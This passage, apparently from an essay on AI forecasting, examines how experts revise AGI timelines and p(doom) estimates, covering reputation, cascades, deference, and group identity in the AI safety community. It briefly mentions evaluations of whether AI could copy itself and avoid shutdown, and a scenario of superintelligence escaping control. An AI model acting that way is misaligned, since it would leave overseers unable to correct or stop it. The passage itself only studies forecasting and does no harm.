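Skilled forecasters start with better information, so they have less to correct later. An audience that knows this will take a bold first estimate as a sign of talent and a large later revision as a sign that the first estimate was poorly informed. Newcomers therefore exaggerate what they have learned to look like fast learners, while established people react too little to new information. Prendergast and Stole derived this result solely from people's desire to look competent, without assuming that employers punish failure more than they reward success.

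This pressure applies in both directions. Someone known for predicting AGI by 2030 will be slow to move to 2040, and so will someone known for predicting 2060. Lamont found that economists make forecasts further from the consensus as they become more established, but this is not a clear test of the model. He measured their distance from other forecasters, which can also grow when someone keeps the same forecast while others revise theirs.

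The pattern can reverse if skilled people's information improves faster than other people's. Suppose two forecasters each receive two clues, all with a typical error of ten years except the skilled forecaster's second, which has an error of five. The skilled forecaster's first revision will typically be 5.8 years and the other's 4.1, so a large revision suggests skill. This could happen when someone first estimates a date from general arguments and later gains access to an AI company's internal data. Explaining what changed helps an audience distinguish such a person from one who was guessing all along.

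### Explaining a miss

Tetlock's study of political experts, published in *Expert Political Judgment*, also covered what they said after their forecasts had failed. He recorded seven kinds of defence. The AI examples below are invented:

| Defence | How it might sound from an AI forecaster |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | "I said AGI by 2027 if spending on chips kept doubling, and it didn't." |
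| Something from outside interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips." |
| It almost happened | "The AI winter I predicted would have come if one big investor had pulled out." |
| Only the timing was off | "Progress will still hit a wall, just later than I said." |
| The subject is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI, so my miss means nothing." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It was better to warn of a disaster too early than too late." |
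| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I gave it a 3% chance, and 3% isn't zero." |

Some experts predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Afterwards, they tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule to survive in South Africa attributed its end to two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

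Tetlock accepted that any of these defences could be correct in a particular case, but he was suspicious because of who used them and when. Experts who had been more confident defended themselves more, and those who relied heavily on defences hardly changed their confidence afterwards. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that experts often said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost never excused other people's in the same way. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to give credit for some of these defences, the experts who explained everything through one big idea still did worse than the others.

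A forecaster who says "only the timing was off" admits that the date was wrong but still defends their account of how AI develops. This is an awkward defence of an AI timeline, because a timeline predicts only timing. It can be reasonable if the forecaster allowed for a late arrival from the start and now revises the estimate by as much as the delay requires.

On 1 January 2027, a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, with a median arrival date at the start of 2037. If 2030 ends without AGI, the remaining 82% has to be scaled up to 100%, which moves the median to mid-2039 even if nothing else has happened. A forecaster who says only the timing was off but keeps the 2037 median needs other evidence that AGI is closer than it had seemed.

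A four-year delay moves this forecaster's median by only two and a half years. A median that recedes by a full year every year makes sense for someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, regardless of progress. Few people who publish AI timelines believe that, so most should be able to point to disappointing news whenever their date slips that quickly.

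The defence is also stronger when the forecast included intermediate steps. If someone predicted that AI would automate programming and then research, and this happens in that order but more slowly, their account has passed a test. If the intermediate steps don't happen, more than the timing was wrong. The same standard applies to a sceptic who predicted that progress would stall in 2025. "It will stall later" is reasonable if the causes they named, such as a shortage of training data, are visibly starting to slow progress, but weak if AI companies have found ways around them.

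It can be legitimate for a forecaster to say that a missed prediction was wrong only about timing, but this doesn't undo the harm to people who relied on the date, such as a student who gave up a long degree because AGI was supposedly three years away. A single miss also isn't enough to show that someone habitually revises too little. That takes a series of revisions, which shouldn't drift in a predictable direction if the forecaster is revising by the right amount.

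### The flood that didn't come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of people clinging to a failed prediction. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The researchers placed observers in her group. According to the book, the believers avoided publicity before the date but began to seek reporters and converts when no flood came. Festinger and his colleagues explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Believers who had given up jobs and possessions couldn't easily admit they had been wrong, but they could ease the discomfort by persuading others.

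In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims were false and that the researchers knew it. The group had sought converts well before the flood was due. After the date passed, Martin recanted, and the group stopped seeking converts and soon broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study.

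Other researchers had already struggled to reproduce the book's result. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a religious group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Its members came out still believing and decided that God had been testing them, but they made no special effort to win converts.

On Kelly's account, the 1954 case can't support the claim that forecasters double down when their predictions fail, whether they expect an AI catastrophe or an AI crash. But people may still keep their wider beliefs after a prediction fails. Martin, for example, went on reporting messages from space beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Giving up a date is easier than giving up the worldview behind it, and someone can revise an AI timeline many times without reconsidering why they expected AGI.

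### What admitting an error costs

All these pressures matter more if forecasters believe that changing their minds will damage their reputations. Scientists seem to overestimate this damage. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which other researchers had failed to replicate a finding. The scientists expected a failed replication to hurt a scientist's reputation more than their colleagues' judgements suggested it would. They also thought better of a scientist who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. The scenarios were imagined, however, and people may be more generous in a questionnaire than on a hiring committee.

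*The Retraction Penalty* (Susan Feng Lu and colleagues, 2013) examined what happened to citations of scientists' earlier papers after a retraction. Those papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations per year compared with similar papers by other people. The loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves, so admitting a mistake didn't carry the broad penalty that a scientist might fear. Honesty may not be the whole explanation, because self-reported errors are probably innocent mistakes, while many of the other retractions involve fraud.

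In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues studied people who change their minds in front of an audience. At a competition for start-up companies, most entrepreneurs refused to back down when judges challenged them with contrary evidence, but those who backed down impressed the judges more. In experiments, observers thought that people who backed down were more intelligent but less confident. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct, which she denies, in four other papers. The results of this paper would be worth replicating.

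Falk and Zimmermann's audience rewarded consistency, while John's rewarded backing down, and the difference may lie in what each audience could see. Holding firm looks foolish to observers who know that strong contrary evidence has appeared, but changing an answer looks like guesswork to those who see only the two answers. An AI forecaster who moves a date by five years and names the result that prompted the change should therefore lose less credibility than one who only gives the new date. The mixed findings on intelligence and confidence also suggest that the harm to reputation depends on the job, since a research group may want the more intelligent colleague and a television producer the more confident guest.

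None of these three studies involved an audience divided into hostile groups, where opponents may celebrate a revision as an admission of error. Their results give reason to doubt that revising an estimate always harms the person who does it, but they can't be used to predict how a particular audience will react to an AI forecaster's revision.

### How far people moved on AI risk

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and very little convergence. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was about 0.4%. According to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential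 Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

A smaller project in April and May 2023 tried to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls among 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse from which humanity could not recover, by 2100:

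| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups' revisions were much closer in size when measured in odds than in percentage points, and odds are the fairer comparison because evidence acts on them. The concerned group's odds fell by 25%, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' odds rose by 20%. In percentage points, it looks as if only the concerned group moved, because its median fell by five points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02. The groups still ended far apart, with the concerned median more than 160 times the sceptics'.

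Some of the changes in estimates also had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding. It also helps explain why they changed their views so little, since people who already know an argument have no reason to update when they hear it again. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, which eight weeks of conversation couldn't supply. Many sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from how often the arrival of humans had led to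 the extinction of large animals.

The participants then looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute gives an example of a useful question for a concerned person whose estimate starts at 25%. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering the estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%, so even a good question will most likely move this person by less than five points.

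Much of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. Both groups thought AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Someone who expects the danger in the 25th century can see several years of rapid AI progress without having much reason to raise their estimate of the risk this century.

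The participants may still have been stubborn. Each had met informed, thoughtful people whose estimates were vastly different, which is a reason to doubt one's own. The institute acknowledges that motivated reasoning, or general outlooks that are hard to put into words, may have played a part. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its results can't show how AI researchers in general respond to argument.

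Later events also haven't settled which group should have moved further. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on four tests of ability, while the experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A superforecaster who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability has good reason to move their AI timeline earlier, but can't tell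 from these results how much to raise their p(doom).

In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thought this was mostly because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Participants could also have wanted to keep agreeing with their group, and the project had no way to distinguish between these explanations.

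## How researchers borrow each other's estimates

Learning from a trusted colleague's change of mind can be sensible, since nobody has time to check every argument about AI. But colleagues also borrow from one another, and someone who treats each borrowed estimate as independent evidence will end up too confident. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1990s, and psychologists have studied it in groups answering factual questions. The direct evidence about AI forecasters is one small survey and a few people's accounts of how they arrived at their numbers.

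### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, people follow earlier statements and so add no evidence of their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form even when everyone is rational and only wants to be right. Unlike the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, nobody in this one cares about looking skilled.

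Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to plan for AGI arriving "soon" or "late", and the two are equally likely at first. Each researcher has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not the clues behind those choices.

Mia goes first and follows her clue, which points to "soon". Noor can work out Mia's clue from her choice. If Noor's own clue also points to "soon", she agrees. If it points to "late", the two clues cancel out and she tosses a coin. If Noor chooses "soon", Omar knows that Mia's clue pointed to "soon" and that Noor's probably did. Together, these outweigh his own clue even if it points to "late", so he chooses "soon" either way. The next person therefore learns nothing about Omar's clue from his choice, and everyone after him also chooses "soon" whatever their own clue. A thousand researchers could agree on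 "soon" because of two clues, one of which may have pointed to "late".

In this example there is a 79% chance that a cascade starts after only two people. If p is the accuracy of each clue, the cascade that eventually forms is correct with probability p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)], or about 75% here. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching others adds only about five percentage points. If 11 researchers showed one another their clues and went with the majority, they would be right 92% of the time.

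A cascade can also collapse easily because little evidence supports it. One new public clue, even if it is no better than each person's private evidence, may be enough to make people start using their own evidence again. A sudden shift in a community's expected dates may mean that the old consensus was poorly supported, but strong new evidence would also cause such a shift.

People with slightly better information can make copying worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, notes that if the first speaker is known to be even a little better informed than the rest, the second should copy them. It mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority. A research group could do the same by asking its newest members for their AI timelines first.

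Date estimates are less prone to true cascades than choices between two options. When people can state any date, even a weak clue shifts their answer slightly, and listeners who know how they reached that answer can work out what the clue was. But people also use timelines to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a degree course, and observers may see only the decision. In ordinary conversation, listeners also seldom know whose opinions a speaker has already factored into a date.

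The review describes a model by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which everyone wrongly assumes that earlier speakers used only their own evidence. Early opinions then count for far too much, even when people share exact numbers. For example, 100 people might state an AGI date in turn, each taking a simple average of their own clue and all the dates they have heard. If the first person's clue points to 2030 and the other 99 clues point to 2040, the first person says 2030 and everyone else says 2035. Those 99 people agree on a date that no one's clue points to, while the average of all 100 clues is very close to 2040.

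Needing even a little effort to gather evidence can stop people from gathering it. In the two-option model, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* shows that the second person has no reason to make the effort to get a clue, since it could at most cancel out the first person's. Everyone then copies the first person. Studying AI timelines properly can take weeks, so many people who could form their own view have good reason to leave the work to someone else.

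### Counting the same evidence twice

A formula shows how much information the group loses. Suppose n people each give an estimate with the same typical error σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is then (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the n opinions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

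effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent opinions. Asking more people hardly helps:

| Correlation between errors | 10 opinions are worth | 100 opinions are worth | Limit, however many people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for more general cases. For AI timelines, the practical danger is overconfidence. If each of ten forecasters is typically wrong by ten years, someone who assumes their errors are independent will expect their average to be off by about 3.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 7.4 years.

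The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, so it isn't the same as agreement. Ten people can agree because each independently found the right answer, without their errors being correlated. Errors can also be correlated without deference, for instance if everyone relies on the same misleading benchmark. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

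### Whom people defer to

Sam Clarke, a researcher in AI governance, observed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that many people who discuss AI timelines online had a date to offer, but few seemed to have worked it out themselves. He worried that they were all updating on one another's views as if these were independent, when most of the knowledge might come from about ten people.

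The post, published on 10 October 2022, invited readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to take a short survey. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did. They named the people or sources to whom they deferred most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and could name themselves. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported the results the following March:

| How often respondents named them | Who |
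|---|---|
| Most often, each at least twice as often as anyone lower in the table | Themselves; Ajeya Cotra |
| Next, each roughly twice as often as anyone lower, or more | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky |
| Less often | Everyone else, including Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys |

The order was much the same when a first choice counted for three points, a second for two and a third for one. Clarke also grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. One group contained Cotra, her 2020 report, Christiano, and Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy. Another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Kokotajlo had his own. Three of the five people named most often were in the first group, so a respondent who listed all three might have had little more than one independent source.

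The survey has serious limits, most of which Clarke acknowledged. Respondents chose to take part after reading a post about deference and may not represent forum users, let alone AI researchers. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide how much thinking makes a view independent. One respondent later admitted that they might have claimed a view of their own when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. Another reader suggested that people might claim independent views because it is "cool" to have them. Either problem would make the survey understate deference.

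The answers are also four years old. Clarke collected them just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey. Kokotajlo has since become much better known through *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander now mostly defers to Kokotajlo's group, so a new survey might well produce a different ranking.

People may borrow risk estimates in the same way. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel discussed a 2022 post, known as "Death with Dignity", in which Yudkowsky said humanity was almost certain to die soon. Garfinkel thought the post contained little real argument and would have had far less impact if someone else had written it. He took its influence as evidence of how much readers deferred to Yudkowsky. This is only one reader's judgement, and some readers may already have known Yudkowsky's arguments from elsewhere.

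### What forecasters say about their own numbers

Some forecasters have described how other people's estimates influenced their own. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes Eli Lifland's notes on his past medians for AGI. His median had moved from 2038 to 2035 by mid-2024, and he wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had leaned toward longer timelines, because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were more likely than others to expect AGI soon.

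In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, close to one Karnofsky had published. Karnofsky had drawn partly on Cotra's report. Someone who asked all three for a date that year and treated the answers as separate opinions might have counted some of Cotra's work three times.

Researchers sometimes change their estimates after a conversation because they heard an argument they could check, rather than out of deference. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he found an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convincing. He added, however, that he had probably found it convincing because recent events had already shaped his intuitions, so even he couldn't fully separate the argument's effect from that of everything else that had influenced him.

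Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, lowers his public estimate of existential risk from AI to account for other people's opinions. In 2024 he said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but gave 10–20% after this adjustment. Because he has given both numbers, listeners can see how much he deferred to others. Someone who hears only the lower number may take it as Hinton's own reading of the evidence, then lower it again because his colleagues are more optimistic.

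In 2016, when people asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at MIRI, why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long explanation of how it could help make AI safe. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He thinks many people followed Yudkowsky into technical research and neglected persuading the world not to build AGI. He also considers the apparent consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade somewhat overconfident and partly unreal, because some who repeat it could defend it only by saying that everyone else believes it.

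These accounts show that even some professional forecasters borrow estimates, but they can't show how common this is, because people who notice and admit their deference may be unusual.

### Does hearing other people's answers help?

Experimenters have used questions with known answers to test how social influence affects people's estimates, and their results at first appeared to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question several times, and between answers some saw nothing, some saw their group's average answer, and some saw every answer in their group.

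Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates more alike, but didn't make their collective estimate more accurate. The right answer was more often near the edge of the group's range or outside it, and the students became more confident. If AI forecasters behave similarly, someone who asks several of them to predict a date and treats the spread of their answers as the range of plausible outcomes will prepare for too few possibilities.

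Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence can make a group's estimates more accurate. They randomly assigned people to groups that answered numerical questions, such as how many calories were in a meal. In decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average answer became more accurate after people saw their contacts' answers. People whose first answers were furthest off tended to revise most, while those closer to the truth changed less and so drew the average towards their answers. In centralised groups, where one person was connected to everyone, the others moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

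Centralised influence isn't always harmful, although Becker's experiment might suggest that AI timelines are less reliable because deference in Clarke's survey was concentrated on a few people. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised groups did better after discussion when people's first answers were fairly evenly spread, but centralised groups did better when a few answers were extremely high.

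A few extreme guesses can distort an average. If nine people expect AGI in 10 years and one expects it in 500, their average is 59 years. If everyone gives extra weight to one member chosen at random, that member will usually be one of the nine, and the group will move towards a more typical answer. AI timelines often have a long tail of very late dates, but this does little to justify following a leading forecaster, because surveys of timelines usually report medians, and the median here is 10 years whatever the tenth person says.

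The experiments also differ from the AI case in two ways that could have opposite effects. In Almaatouq's model, anyone is equally likely to be the influential person, while people presumably deferred to Cotra because she had studied the question in unusual depth. That should make deferring to her more useful than following a random member of a group. The participants also gave their first answers before hearing anyone else's. But most people who join a discussion of AI timelines today have already heard other people's dates, so there may be no independent first answers to average.

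### Whether to defer

The simplest argument for deferring to experts is that few people can assess trends in computing power, the limits of current training methods and the economics of AI companies, and those who can may have worked on the question for years. Averaging estimates also helps, and *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) describes it as a simple but effective way to improve forecasts.

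The average of several forecasts is never further from the truth than the forecasts themselves are on average. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2034 and 2049, and it arrives in 2036. They are wrong by 8, 2 and 13 years, which averages 7.7, but the average of their dates is 2037, wrong by only one year. If AGI arrives in 2027 instead, all three are too late, and their average is wrong by ten years, the same as the average error from picking one of them at random. Averaging helps only when some forecasts are too early and others too late, so it can't fix a mistake that everyone shares.

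A LessWrong post from March 2026, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, begins with a sceptical argument for deferring to others. Its author thought they were very unlikely to form a better view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, and half-jokingly considered rolling a die to pick a forecaster and planning a career around the result. Averaging the forecasts would have been better than rolling a die, but it wouldn't have solved the problem the author raises next. Someone who wants to defer still has to choose between prediction sites, company leaders, academics and Yudkowsky, and that choice requires a judgement about what makes someone worth believing.

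A serious difficulty in deferring to others on AI timelines is that choosing whom to trust already requires an opinion about AI. Superforecasters have excellent records on other subjects but underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts did. Someone who defers to superforecasters puts general forecasting skill ahead of knowledge of the subject and recent results, while someone who defers to AI specialists does the reverse.

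The author eventually rejected "blind" deference in favour of a "mindful" kind, which involves learning the arguments behind an expert's number. Their main reasons were that someone who just copies a number can't tell how new evidence should change it, that useful work on AI requires understanding why experts believe what they do, and that surveys and prediction markets need participants who think independently. They didn't claim that learning the arguments would make them more accurate than the expert. They also admitted that endless reasoning about whom to trust had let them feel rigorous without studying AI itself.

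Benson-Tilsen considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI, but thought that deferring to him had done harm. He believed that some deference was unavoidable and that people should at least say when they were deferring. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time LessWrong contributor, was more critical of deference. He replied that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious at the time, and that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on the main questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that even one of those questions could take a whole career.

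Dai's standard seems fair for people who publish forecasts or decide how to spend large research budgets. It is much less realistic for a student choosing a degree or a lawyer drafting AI rules, who needs a reasonable date now and may do best by averaging the estimates of well-informed people.

The effective-number formula also suggests that newcomers should consider how independent their estimates are, as well as whether they can forecast better than Kokotajlo or Cotra. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group is equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasters, and adding 90 more like them raises that to only 2.0. One independent newcomer whose typical error is twice as large would add 0.25, more than the other 90 combined. The group gets this benefit only if it knows that the newcomer's estimate is independent and weights it correctly. A newcomer who has read the same reports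 and followed the same benchmarks as everyone else will be less independent than they think.

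## How estimates came to mark group membership

When people take their AI timelines and p(doom) from those around them, their estimates also show which group they belong to. Labels such as "doomer", "accelerationist" and "AGI-pilled" then identify people with a position. The direct evidence consists of essays, forum arguments, one ethnography and a few small surveys. The controlled experiments on identity and reasoning are about politics rather than AI.

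### From planning figure to opening question

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a comment on LessWrong in 2009. The abbreviation was convenient for people deciding how much effort AI safety deserved, and economists still use it for planning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four components and examines how much a planner would pay to reduce the total to zero.

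After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Hinton and other prominent researchers spoke publicly about the danger of AI, and the term "p(doom)" reached a much wider audience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it a serious metric for researchers, policymakers and industry leaders, but adds that there is no standard method for calculating it. People also began using "What's your p(doom)?" to start conversations, and compiled lists of famous answers.

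*The Economics of p(doom)* took its examples from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The estimates range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Hinton's figure is roughly his estimate before he adjusts it for other people's opinions. A list with one number beside each name omits that detail, but it lets readers quickly compare people's views.

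One LessWrong contributor who was worried about extinction argued that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a word that shows whether a speaker belongs to a group, but called the argument speculation. The contributor wrote that members celebrate when a powerful person uses the term, and that some give a high figure to show they belong. Outsiders find this easy to mock. The contributor recalled a joke on Twitter that anyone with too low a p(doom) would now be kept out of effective altruism's "cuddle pile".

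Using the term "p(doom)" sends a different signal from giving a high estimate. Someone who asks "What's your p(doom)?" shows they know the community's vocabulary, even if their own answer is 1%. Another commenter objected that believing AI may well kill everyone distinguishes the group far more than any phrase, so avoiding the phrase would gain little. The contributor replied that people often react more to familiar phrases than to ideas. Researchers could test these claims by randomly varying the wording of the same survey question.

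### What labels add

"Doomer" usually means someone who is pessimistic about AI, but it has no agreed threshold. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed it meant a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked people at a party and found that their definitions differed. The writer's main complaint was that the label turns a belief based on current evidence into a lasting trait. As a result, someone who revises their estimate seems to be leaving a group.

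Critics can also use a label to answer many people at once. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes "doomer circles" in which people expect AI to become superintelligent, escape control and possibly wipe out humanity. It then argues against that scenario. Someone whose p(doom) is 15%, mainly because of AI-designed viruses, could get the same label without accepting most of the scenario.

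"Accelerationist" describes someone's preference that AI advance as fast as possible, and an accelerationist could in principle believe that AI poses considerable danger. "AGI-pilled" alludes to *The Matrix*, the film in which taking a red pill reveals the real world. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi sorts people by how many pills they have taken. The AI-pilled accept what AI can already do, the AGI-pilled expect it to do much more, and the ASI-pilled expect it to do almost everything better than people within a natural lifetime. Zvi is ASI-pilled and considers two of the four possible positions unreasonable.

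These labels describe how capable someone expects AI to become, so they fit a person who expects superintelligence to go well as easily as one who expects extinction. But in this metaphor, raising one's expectations of AI is waking up, and there is no respectable term for someone who lowers them because of new evidence.

Nobody seems to have tested whether labels make AI forecasters slower to revise their views. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students stuck to answers they had written themselves. A label that people choose, such as "AGI-pilled", is closer to that kind of commitment than "doomer", which is mostly used by other people and which the person described can reject.

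### Why estimates cluster

Estimates may cluster by group partly because worried people are more likely to join AI safety groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students put the risk from AI at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, so the average is 4.8%. If half of the worried students and only ten of the others join an AI safety group, the group's average will be about 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

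The forecaster Nuño Sempere has emphasised that arguments about AI risk are selected before newcomers hear them. People worried about AI have spent years finding and improving arguments for the danger, and few people have put as much work into arguments against it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers also built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, where newcomers may meet few critics.

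Suppose each side has ten equally strong arguments, each of which should double or halve a listener's odds that the danger is real. A newcomer to a worried group who starts at 5%, hears five arguments for the danger and two against, and assumes these are a fair sample will rise to about 30%. In a sceptical group, the same person might hear five against and two for, and would fall to 0.7%. The newcomer weighs the arguments correctly in both cases, but hearing all 20 would have left them at 5%.

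Members may also influence one another after they join. Lifland suspected this had happened to his median AGI forecast. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may leave believing the conclusions even if they skimmed the texts or noticed that they were confused.

All three processes can operate in the same group, but they predict different things:

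| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people join | Newcomers have high estimates when they arrive | Ask people before they join and again a year later |
| Newcomers meet a biased selection of arguments | Estimates depend on the reading list, even for people who study alone | Randomly assign people the usual list or a balanced one |
| Members influence one another | Estimates move towards friends' numbers without new arguments | Randomly show some members their group's numbers |

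A study that follows people over time would also have to track those who leave the group. If members quit when they stop worrying, the group's average risk estimate will rise without anyone becoming more worried.

The fullest description of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). This ethnography covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

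The ethnography begins with an imagined student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, picks a career on the community's advice and then follows its research online. All three explanations could apply to this student. The ethnography shows how members' paths are connected, but it doesn't measure how their estimates change along the way. By design, it also leaves out parallel communities, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit.

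In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk, agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AI able to fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy was 2033. The risk question didn't mention AI, so the answers aren't strictly p(doom)s, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war.

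A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos by some of the community's central figures, and then presented the attendees' opinions as what leaders in the field think. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. A single survey can't show how much the choice of attendees and the recommended memos each affected the answers.

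The answers also ranged from 5% to 95%, with a quarter at about 14% or below. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, likewise found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. Meanwhile, the median answer among researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. It is therefore hard to infer which group a person belongs to from a p(doom) of 15%, and much easier from one of 95% or 0.01%.

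### What worried and unworried experts know

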